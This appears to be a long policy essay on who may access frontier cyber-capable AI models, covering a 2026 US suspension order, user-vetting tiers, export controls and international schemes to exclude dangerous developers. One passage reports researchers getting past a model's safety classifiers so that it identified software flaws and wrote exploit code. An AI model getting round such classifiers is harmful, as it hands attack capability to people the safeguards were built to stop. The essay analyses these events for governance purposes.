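On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that partners were chosen by how much harm a successful attack on their code could do. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much a partner needs protection, but not how far it can be trusted. A water company that serves millions may still have poor password security, so Anthropic also required new partners to meet security standards before getting access.

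Most defenders remained outside Anthropic's programme. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the programme's roughly 200 partners would be 0.2 per cent of it. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies had competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also needed an AI developer to grant them access.

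Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and never presented the restriction as permanent.

On 9 June Anthropic added a second way to get access, keeping Mythos 5 for a few Glasswing partners but releasing its more heavily safeguarded twin, Fable 5, to everyone. Fable's safeguards screen requests rather than users, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that read the exchange and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything useful for an attack.

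### The order of 12 June

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

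Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

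Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it used, so others could check. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although Anthropic expects somebody eventually will.

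Evidence of unauthorised access is much weaker. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* summarises another account, in which one trigger was access by SK Telecom, a South Korean partner. If that account is right, officials were worried about a company that Anthropic had deliberately given access.

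The government retreated in two steps. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Within two weeks, the criterion for access had changed from a person's nationality to their employer, so a Chinese engineer at a listed company could use the model but an American at an unlisted one could not.

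On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warning of serious bypasses, and staff and compute for joint research.

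### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department had used export controls, which were designed for physical goods. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that such controls have historically fared far worse on software and data than on physical goods. According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, officials can enforce controls on goods because goods have serial numbers and pass through places where someone can inspect them, whereas software can be distributed without a ship or a warehouse.

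The usual example of software spreading despite export controls is PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. It spread abroad over the internet, and people all over the world were using it by the time American prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 1996. Controls on software can also restrict people they aren't aimed at. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among mostly Western states, added rules on "intrusion software". Moussouris helped renegotiate the rules, and winning exemptions for defensive work took years.

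A model on its developer's servers is easier to control than PGP was. Anthropic shut off two models worldwide within hours of receiving a letter, which no government could do with smuggled chips. Sherman's comparison therefore best fits models whose weights are already public. But Anthropic couldn't separate permitted users from forbidden ones as quickly, so a selective ban on a hosted model is hard to enforce even though a total ban is easy.

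The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably doesn't count, because the user never sees the weights or the code, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Letting a foreign employee work directly with the weights is more likely to count, since the weights are the technology itself. The government's authority was thus stronger over the few people who could have copied the model than over the millions who could only ask it questions. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

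The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. The export lawyer Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have long covered intangible technology. A model that can help both defenders and attackers resembles other things they cover. Commerce could also argue that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the technology. Hoefer adds that a government can't "un-export a capability" once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model offers attackers something new, they may act too late.

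Hoefer contrasts this with judging a model by what it adds to the tools attackers already have. By that test, the evidence from Kimi K2.7 and Haiku 4.5 was nearly decisive, because barring foreigners from Fable kept nothing from them that they couldn't already get. But officials couldn't have known this on the first evening, and checking took about two weeks. A short suspension during the check was defensible, but barring only foreigners was much less so, because an American criminal who knows a bypass can use it just as well.

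### Government approval of users

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up what it called a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Mingyan Liu explains how it works in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). National security agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers for access to those models up to 30 days before the models go to "trusted partners", and it works with industry to choose the partners. The executive order contains no criteria for choosing them.

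The president's order also states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to lawfully impose one. But within weeks, OpenAI was acting much as a licensed company would.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the request of two White House offices it began with about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI published no criteria for choosing the companies. It objected to making the process permanent, arguing that it keeps good tools from users who need them, including cyberdefenders. The administration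 agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

Later that month, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the companies now needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. It described the change as part of a government programme called Gold Eagle (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since a developer may readily volunteer after seeing the government switch off a competitor's best product.

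The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, since a published test would help developers train a model to score below the threshold. It is harder to justify for the partner criteria, because without them a hospital network that the government turns down can't tell whether to improve its security, find a different sponsor or give up. Conner also fears that officials could use unpublished criteria to favour their friends.

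Liu proposes having the standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and letting research centres that don't depend on developers' money check the NSA's standards. Officials would still make the final decision.

### Vetting users one by one

Meanwhile, the developers gave more people access to their strongest models. In September, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to three tiers of security workers under the Cyber Verification Program.

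Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. They need a government-issued photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which allows up to 75 people to develop attack tools and test systems with the owner's permission. A testing firm must show evidence such as an accreditation or a credit for finding a published flaw. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and uses secure logins. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows 25 people per organisation, and involves the US government in every review.

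In six months, access to this class of model had expanded from about 50 chosen organisations to any bug hunter who could show a passport and give a plausible account of their work. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the lower tiers keep more of the safeguards. It still suggests how quickly access widens when customers want these models and competitors are catching up.

### Which criteria would stop a harmful actor

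Sorting users by task works only if someone can tell defensive work from an attack. The request alone is often not enough, because a defender and a thief both want to know where a program is weak. Knowing who owns the system helps more, so Anthropic asks in-house attack testers to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test. A criminal would have to lie about this, and investigators can check the claim. But no check on the task would catch an employee of a real power company who turns malicious.

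Identity checks and work records are probably the best defence against ordinary criminals. They make it slow and expensive to replace a closed account, which the laboratories accused of distillation could do cheaply. Like any screening for intent, they work less well against a patient person with a clean record. They also disadvantage honest newcomers, who have no certificates or published findings yet.

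Restricting access by nationality reduces the number of dangerous users, but crudely. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so if dangerous individuals are spread evenly, barring everyone else removes 96 per cent of them, along with 96 per cent of harmless users. A lottery that admitted one person in 25 would do as well. Nationality is more useful for screening out hackers who work for hostile states, but those states can supply false papers, and North Korean workers have already obtained remote jobs at American companies under stolen American identities.

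Commercial standing also affected who got access, whether or not anyone intended it. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were very large American companies. That is partly a good sign, since billions of people rely on their software, and large companies have security departments and reputations to lose. But they also have thousands of employees, and a company's size gives no information about any of them, so a rule that favours large companies keeps out most harmful actors only because it keeps out most people.

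A developer could combine these criteria, for example by verifying a user's identity, checking that they have permission to test a particular system, and giving them only the abilities the job requires. Anthropic's tiers are fairly close to this. The combination should stop most criminals and some state hackers from using the models to hack. It would do little to stop someone from making a pathogen if one answer might be all they need, and nothing to stop anyone who can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

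### Defenders and allies outside the gate

Each refusal also leaves someone less protected. The order of 12 June cut off foreign defenders and, in practice, American ones. Glasswing partners probably lost little, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker than Mythos 5. Defenders outside Glasswing lost Fable and had no such substitute. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government urging it to reverse the order.

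Allied institutions had begun to rely on this access. Ten days before the order, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had joined Glasswing. When the government first relented, it cleared only organisations in the United States for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its international partners.

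CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, concluded that allies were right to wonder whether they could rely on the United States as a partner and on American companies as suppliers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a longer-term change in which the choice of who may use these models moves from open politics into national security. Foreign governments would then depend on decisions they couldn't see or appeal against.

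An ally in that position has reason to prefer a model that nobody can withdraw, even if it is somewhat weaker. In Raschka's December comparison, the best such model was Chinese.

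## Enforcing exclusion across jurisdictions

No government has authority over AI developers everywhere. In June 2026 a letter from the US government was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models, but the same letter would have had no force against Moonshot, a Chinese company. A developer that can't lawfully publish a dangerous model in one jurisdiction may be able to publish it from another, for anyone in the world to download.

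The other obstacles that Casper named are the laws against espionage, competition law, and each member's temptation to let the others pay.

### What companies may lawfully do to a rival

An AI company that suspects a competitor is building something reckless can complain to a regulator, but it can't gather the evidence by hacking. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal the competitor's trade secrets, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into its computers. Neither law makes an exception for people who want to prevent a catastrophe.

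Intelligence agencies have more freedom because international law contains no general ban on peacetime spying, although the target country may imprison spies. Sabotage is harder to justify because destroying a foreign data centre would probably count as a use of force under the United Nations Charter, which permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

Competition law restricts more peaceful methods. An American company may usually choose its own customers, but competitors who agree to shut somebody out risk running an illegal boycott, even if they have a respectable reason. In the 1930s a guild of American dress manufacturers boycotted shops that sold copies of its members' designs. The guild argued that it was protecting its members from piracy, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941. In 1978 the Court also rejected a claim by an engineers' society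 that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. If the leading AI companies jointly persuaded chipmakers not to supply a reckless start-up, they would be using a similar argument to justify excluding a competitor.

A government can remove this obstacle on its own territory by banning the sale or by exempting the companies from antitrust law. The US Defense Production Act gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims if they cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved. Medical suppliers coordinated under such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Foreign competition authorities could still object.

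Law also makes companies easier to exclude than states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that even places that lag in technology can fine a multinational like Google billions of dollars, while states often break their treaties with impunity. They expect this advantage to shrink as governments take more control of AI development.

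### Who pays

Governments that want exclusion still have to pay for inspectors, give up some chip sales and put up with the anger of excluded countries. Suppose that five states would each gain $4 billion a year from exclusion, and that it would cost $10 billion a year in total.

| States that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
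| 5 | 2 | +2 | – |
| 4 | 2.5 | +1.5 | +4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | +0.7 | +4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | +4 |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | +4 |

No state will pay alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 4. If all five pay equal shares, each is better off by 2, but any one would do better by dropping out, as long as the other four carried on. Once only three are paying, none gains by leaving, because the remaining two would lose money by continuing and would give up. A group of three could therefore be stable, but it might never form if each state waits to be one of the two that pay nothing.

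A state with much more at stake than the others can solve the problem alone. If one of the five gained 12, it would contribute the whole 10 itself and still be 2 ahead. The United States came fairly close to this position with nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research arguing that Washington gave nonproliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe. The members could also withhold some of the benefits, such as advanced chips, from states that don't contribute.

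### The weakest jurisdiction

Money isn't enough if exclusion depends on every jurisdiction enforcing its rules. Suppose that 20 jurisdictions have capable developers, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of enforcing its rules successfully for a year. If failures are independent across jurisdictions and years, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, for one year and below 1 per cent for five. For a 90 per cent chance of one year without a failure, each jurisdiction would need to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

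In practice, failures in different countries would be linked. A country that relaxed its rules to attract developers would put pressure on its neighbours to do the same, while a shared inspectorate might make all of them more reliable. A lapse is also harmless if nobody in the country can build or steal a dangerous model. Still, the calculation supports relying on few jurisdictions, since the chance of a year without failure rises to 77 per cent with five instead of 20.

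### Who enforces the rules, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the possible arrangements by who enforces them and by whether they restrict a technology's development, spread or use.

| | Professions and companies | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional limits on research | Agreed caps on the technology | International verification |
| Spread | Norms about what to publish | Nonproliferation | International monopoly |
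| Use | Voluntary good practice | National standards | International regulation |

Professional self-restraint has worked when experts agreed and had little to gain from breaking the agreement. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had paused some experiments beforehand, and the rules let the work resume. A later Asilomar meeting on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risks. Professional disapproval has little effect on people who expect enormous profits, and even less on people outside the profession.

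National standards can control how companies use AI, but a government that fears falling behind may exempt its own military. For technologies that could shift the balance of power, Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore see only four workable options: nonproliferation combined with norms of use, verified limits on development, an international monopoly, and dominance by a single state. Most of the main proposals for enforcing exclusion across borders are versions of these.

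### One state's rules applied abroad

A state that controls an essential input can regulate foreigners without their consent. The United States can do this because chip companies around the world depend on American design software. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules to chips that foreign factories made with American tools for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The American government grants or refuses licences, investigates suspicious sales, and fines offenders or cuts off their access to American technology. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei without a licence.

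US export controls are the quickest way to start because they need no treaty. But the rules can change with every president, and allies bear some of the cost without having a vote. The controls also give other countries more reason to develop tools without American technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the leverage will last. Nor does that leverage extend to finished models, so Washington can't stop Moonshot from publishing its weights even if it denies the company chips.

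### A club of chip suppliers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would turn the American chip controls into a club with entry conditions. An international AI agency would check how each country regulates its frontier developers, and members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed would lose its supply but could regain it by improving its rules.

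To detect breaches, members would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Auditors would later check suppliers at random. The agreement would not affect ordinary trade, since advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

The proposal needs only a few reliable jurisdictions, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making a chip have only one supplier. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Cutting off a country's chip supply should also be an effective punishment, because advanced chips go out of date so quickly that the country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

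But a country that loses its supply keeps the chips it already has, and these may be enough to build or run something dangerous. Belfield also wrote in 2024 that most assessments found little smuggling, but smuggling now looks more common than that. The inspections could also take a long time to arrange. The IAEA took some thirteen years after its founding to settle on its model inspection agreement.

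China is the hardest problem. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, partly because members would worry about Chinese espionage. The Chinese developers of the best open-weight models would be outside it, and anyone the club refused could download those models. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to earn access to chips, which the export controls of 2024 did not. That is a real incentive, but China would have to accept foreign judgement of its AI laws in return.

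The closest existing group is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates followed in January. Pax Silica is a supplier club, but it lacks Belfield's main condition. Its declaration commits members to cooperate on supply chains but doesn't make their access to chips depend on how they regulate developers. Belfield had named the Emirates as a country that might resent this condition.

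### Trade limited to certified jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes using trade restrictions to press governments to regulate civilian AI. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions whose rules met a common standard. Participating states would refuse imports whose production involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling chips to those jurisdictions. The organisation's inspectors would check whether each government enforced its rules, leaving the government to check individual companies.

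Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international safety standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the country's rating in 2023. In finance, the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering, and it now has 40 members. Banks treat countries on its warning lists with more suspicion, which gives those governments a reason to improve.

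This method suits the problem of a single permissive jurisdiction, because a country with lax regulation would lose its export markets. But customs officers can't tell by inspecting a shirt or a drug whether an uncertified AI system helped to design it. A very large economy could ignore the threat or challenge the restrictions under trade law. China brought a complaint against the American chip controls to the World Trade Organization in 2022, and the United States answered that the organisation shouldn't judge matters of national security.

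Certification also covers only civilian AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who include Trager, conclude that it can't stop governments from racing to build military systems. Certification would do little to restrain a group that wants to cause a catastrophe and has nothing to export, unless its own government polices it.

### One international developer

MAGIC, the single international developer proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would be open to every country. Members would share scientific discoveries and eventually the profits, but only a small, carefully vetted staff would do the most advanced research. Outside MAGIC, members would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and order cloud companies to block them. Members would also check one another's enforcement and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated.

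A monopoly makes breaches easier to recognise. If only one organisation may train large models, any other large training run is a violation, whatever its purpose, and inspectors don't have to work out whether each country's models are safe. American officials and scientists reached the same conclusion about nuclear energy in 1946. They unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspecting national programmes, and their Acheson–Lilienthal report, the basis for the Baruch Plan, recommended an international owner instead.

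Somebody might seize the monopoly, or its managers might misuse it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building the monopoly's data centres somewhere that any major power could destroy them, or designing the chips so that a training run starts only when several governments supply their keys. Both ideas would give suspicious governments a veto, though the first would also make the data centres easier to attack.

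MAGIC would also need exceptional secrecy, because one theft would give the thief the best model in the world. The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, is a poor example of government secrecy because Soviet spies learned so much from it, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that governments can keep large projects secret.

Hausenloy and colleagues also do not address how anyone would persuade the United States and China to close their most advanced projects. Even if both agreed, MAGIC would not remove models below the threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues consider largely controllable. People who can download such a model may still use it to attack others, so the threshold would have to be low enough to cover every model that could help cause a catastrophe.

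### A verified halt

Under a halt, nobody would be allowed to develop more dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit the size of training runs while preserving access to today's safe applications. Because the parties would not trust each other, inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them. Belfield describes one possible check, in which inspectors could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing about the computation itself.

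The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or help cheats evade inspection. Such research is harder to find than a data centre, since a small team can do much of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives an example of research that negotiators might want to ban: methods for training a model across scattered computers, which would make hidden training easier. The paper describes inspectors working for a technical body, perhaps staffed by representatives of some of the member countries. The body's membership affects both whether countries will accept it and how much sensitive information might leak.

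Inspectors also have to be fast. If they need three months to discover a secret project and governments need two more to stop it, a cheat who can finish in four months will succeed. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a government will refuse to sign a treaty if it expects its rivals to be ahead should the treaty collapse.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and would then secretly continue too. Scher and colleagues try to address this problem with a treaty that includes verification, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

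The historical record partly supports the sceptics. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms-control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but they could rely on nuclear weapons instead, and the Soviet Union still violated the convention. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 but withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

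The record on inspections is better. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Both had other missiles that could do much the same job, so they gave up less than they would by halting AI. Inspections are also harder to accept when a weapon depends on secrecy. An inspector can count a country's bombs without making them less powerful, but one who learns how a cyberweapon works can make it useless.

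Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that limits are easier to agree on before one country has a clear lead, because a country that doesn't know whether it will win has more reason to limit the race. The small gap between American and Chinese models makes exclusion harder, since dangerous abilities spread quickly. But if they are right, it may also make limits easier to agree on, because neither country has a large lead to give up.

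In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose starting with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI if governments later decide to. This requires less of governments, since they don't have to agree now that a halt is necessary. Barnett and Scher think a halt might last for decades.

### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. They argue that if a superpower's AI project could let it dominate the world, or risked a loss of control, rival superpowers would try to stop the project, and that each will hold back because it knows this. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

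Any state that can disrupt a project takes part in this arrangement, so there is no admissions procedure. Spies would watch for dangerous projects. Agents might then corrupt training data or quietly damage the software, and hackers might attack the cooling or power supply. If these failed, a state might bomb the data centre. A government could try to protect the data centre by building it underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could interfere throughout.

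To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack and what form it would take. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that states do not attack data centres that only run chatbots. None of this would deter terrorists, who have no large data centre to sabotage.

Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would be stable. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and damage it. That balance could disappear if companies improve their security, or if developers learn to train models across many smaller sites. They rate the arrangement's risk of misuse as low but its risk of war as high.

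The threat also has to be believable. Suppose a government values success at 100 and would lose 50 if rivals disabled its project. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above two-thirds. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project, a 70 per cent chance of deciding to attack and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the combined chance is only about 45 per cent, and the government goes ahead. The government has reason to doubt that rivals would decide to attack, since nobody bombed North Korea's nuclear programme before it had a weapon.

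Covert sabotage also fails to deter a government that doesn't detect it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government that blames a software fault will try again. To deter it, the saboteurs would have to let it know that the failure was deliberate, and so risk retaliation.

### Why nonproliferation has the best record

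Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that, among the multilateral options, only nonproliferation has a strong precedent for a powerful military technology. Their model, called "NPT+" after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would limit advanced AI to a few states, set norms for how those states use it, and compensate everyone else with access to AI's benefits.

Powerful states like such an arrangement because it preserves their advantage. They can track goods that cross borders without letting inspectors into their own laboratories. Cheating also threatens them less, since a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power much less than the first did. A few suppliers can also begin without everyone's consent.

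Groups of states that restrict exports tend to weaken because members want to sell to outsiders and they overlook violations by friendly states. During the Cold War, Western governments kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc through a strict committee called CoCom. After the Cold War, they replaced it with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

The precedent may not apply to AI if the members never lose interest in racing each other. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, more warheads added little, so the two countries could agree to limit them. If every improvement in AI brings a further advantage, the members will keep taking risks however well they exclude others. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this question unsettled and say it is too soon to choose between the options.

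This finding is more encouraging about keeping others from getting chips than about keeping them from getting model weights, because no group of states has ever had to contain a weapon that one careless member could put online.

### Why excluded states may build their own

Compensation has to persuade countries that could otherwise develop advanced AI together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, call them "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources outside the United States and China. They argue that if these countries rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, withhold the best models or cut them off, but if they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces will fall behind.

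No bridge power can easily solve this alone. In a partial count of AI supercomputers from October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips, while the other six G7 members together had 79,000. A leading training run could cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and the cluster to run it on could cost $20.6 billion.

Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose a joint project. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each, and 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The second figure overstates how many researchers the bridge powers can draw on, since it includes people who grew up in Canada or France but now work in California and would have to be willing to move.

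Downloading open-weight models would be much cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues consider it unsafe to rely on them long term, because licences can forbid military use and they expect security agencies to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. The better governments get at restricting open weights, the stronger the case for an independent project. The American order of June 2026, which came seven months after the blueprint, also strengthened that case.

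Even a careful multinational project that is not a bad actor by Casper's test would create another set of weights that thieves could steal, and another group of governments that might one day publish them. The existing members could try to make the project unnecessary by guaranteeing allies access to their models. But such a promise is easy to break, and the most convincing guarantee would be a copy of the weights on an ally's own machines, which would make that ally a member.

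### Where the United States and China stand

Any lasting arrangement would need to include the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable developers. President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but so far they have agreed on very little that would exclude anyone.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May but signed no agreement on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). U.S. and Chinese officials had held a first dialogue on AI by the time Xi visited Washington in late September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At that summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new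 working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The Chinese account of the September talks comes closest to addressing exclusion. Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'* that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. This could mean keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, or only exchanging information about fraud.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. They still disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Shortly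 before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China.

Rivals can work together to exclude others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. But to act on it, they would first need to agree on a test for which models are dangerous, and a discussion that leaves superintelligence undefined doesn't provide one.

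They would also have to stop their own developers from publishing the weights of any model that met the test. China would probably lose more from this, because its companies publish the best open-weight models, and Roytburg describes Beijing as using them to court other countries. China might reasonably want something in return, most obviously chips, which the United States is trying to withhold.

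Each country would then need to protect unpublished weights and warn the other if somebody stole them. The new incident channel could carry these warnings if both governments agreed. They would need common rules for selling chips and renting out computing power to third countries, or a buyer that one country refused could turn to the other. Both would have to screen the customers of their strongest hosted models, and each would want some way to check that the other was doing all this.

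Even a complete agreement between the United States and China would bind only their own developers. Mistral, a French company, also publishes the weights of some of its models. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models and France allowed Mistral to continue, the people the agreement was meant to exclude could download a French model instead. The American and Chinese governments would therefore have to offer France something worth more than its independence in AI, or threaten it with a loss of chips or trade.

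## When the danger lies inside the closed group

A dictator who kept transformative AI from everyone else would satisfy exclusivity perfectly. Casper therefore treats benevolence and stability as separate requirements, and he expects both to be hard to meet. Companies, including fossil fuel companies, have often harmed the planet for profit, and most billionaires don't become altruistic once they have more money than they could ever spend. A decent regime can also become corrupt, because control over much of the world gives its members an unusually strong reason to seize power from each other.

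Exclusion can make a bad regime harder to remove. If a group has stopped everyone else from building transformative AI, nobody outside it has comparable means to resist when the group misuses its own.

### What a smaller group gains and loses

Suppose each possible member has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful or becoming so later. A group of one then has a 5 per cent chance of containing a harmful member. In a group of five, where each member has its own AI system, the chance that at least one is harmful is 23 per cent.

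But a lone member who turns harmful faces no opposition, while a harmful member of the larger group has four rivals with similar AI. If those rivals stopped each harmful member 80 per cent of the time, the larger group's risk of catastrophe would fall to about 5 per cent, the same as for a group of one. If they succeeded more often, the group of five would be safer.

Whether the other members could stop a harmful member depends on the kind of harm. They would have little chance of preventing the release of a pathogen, but taking over a country usually takes longer, which gives others time to react. Adding members therefore tends to increase the danger of mass destruction and reduce the danger of permanent dictatorship.

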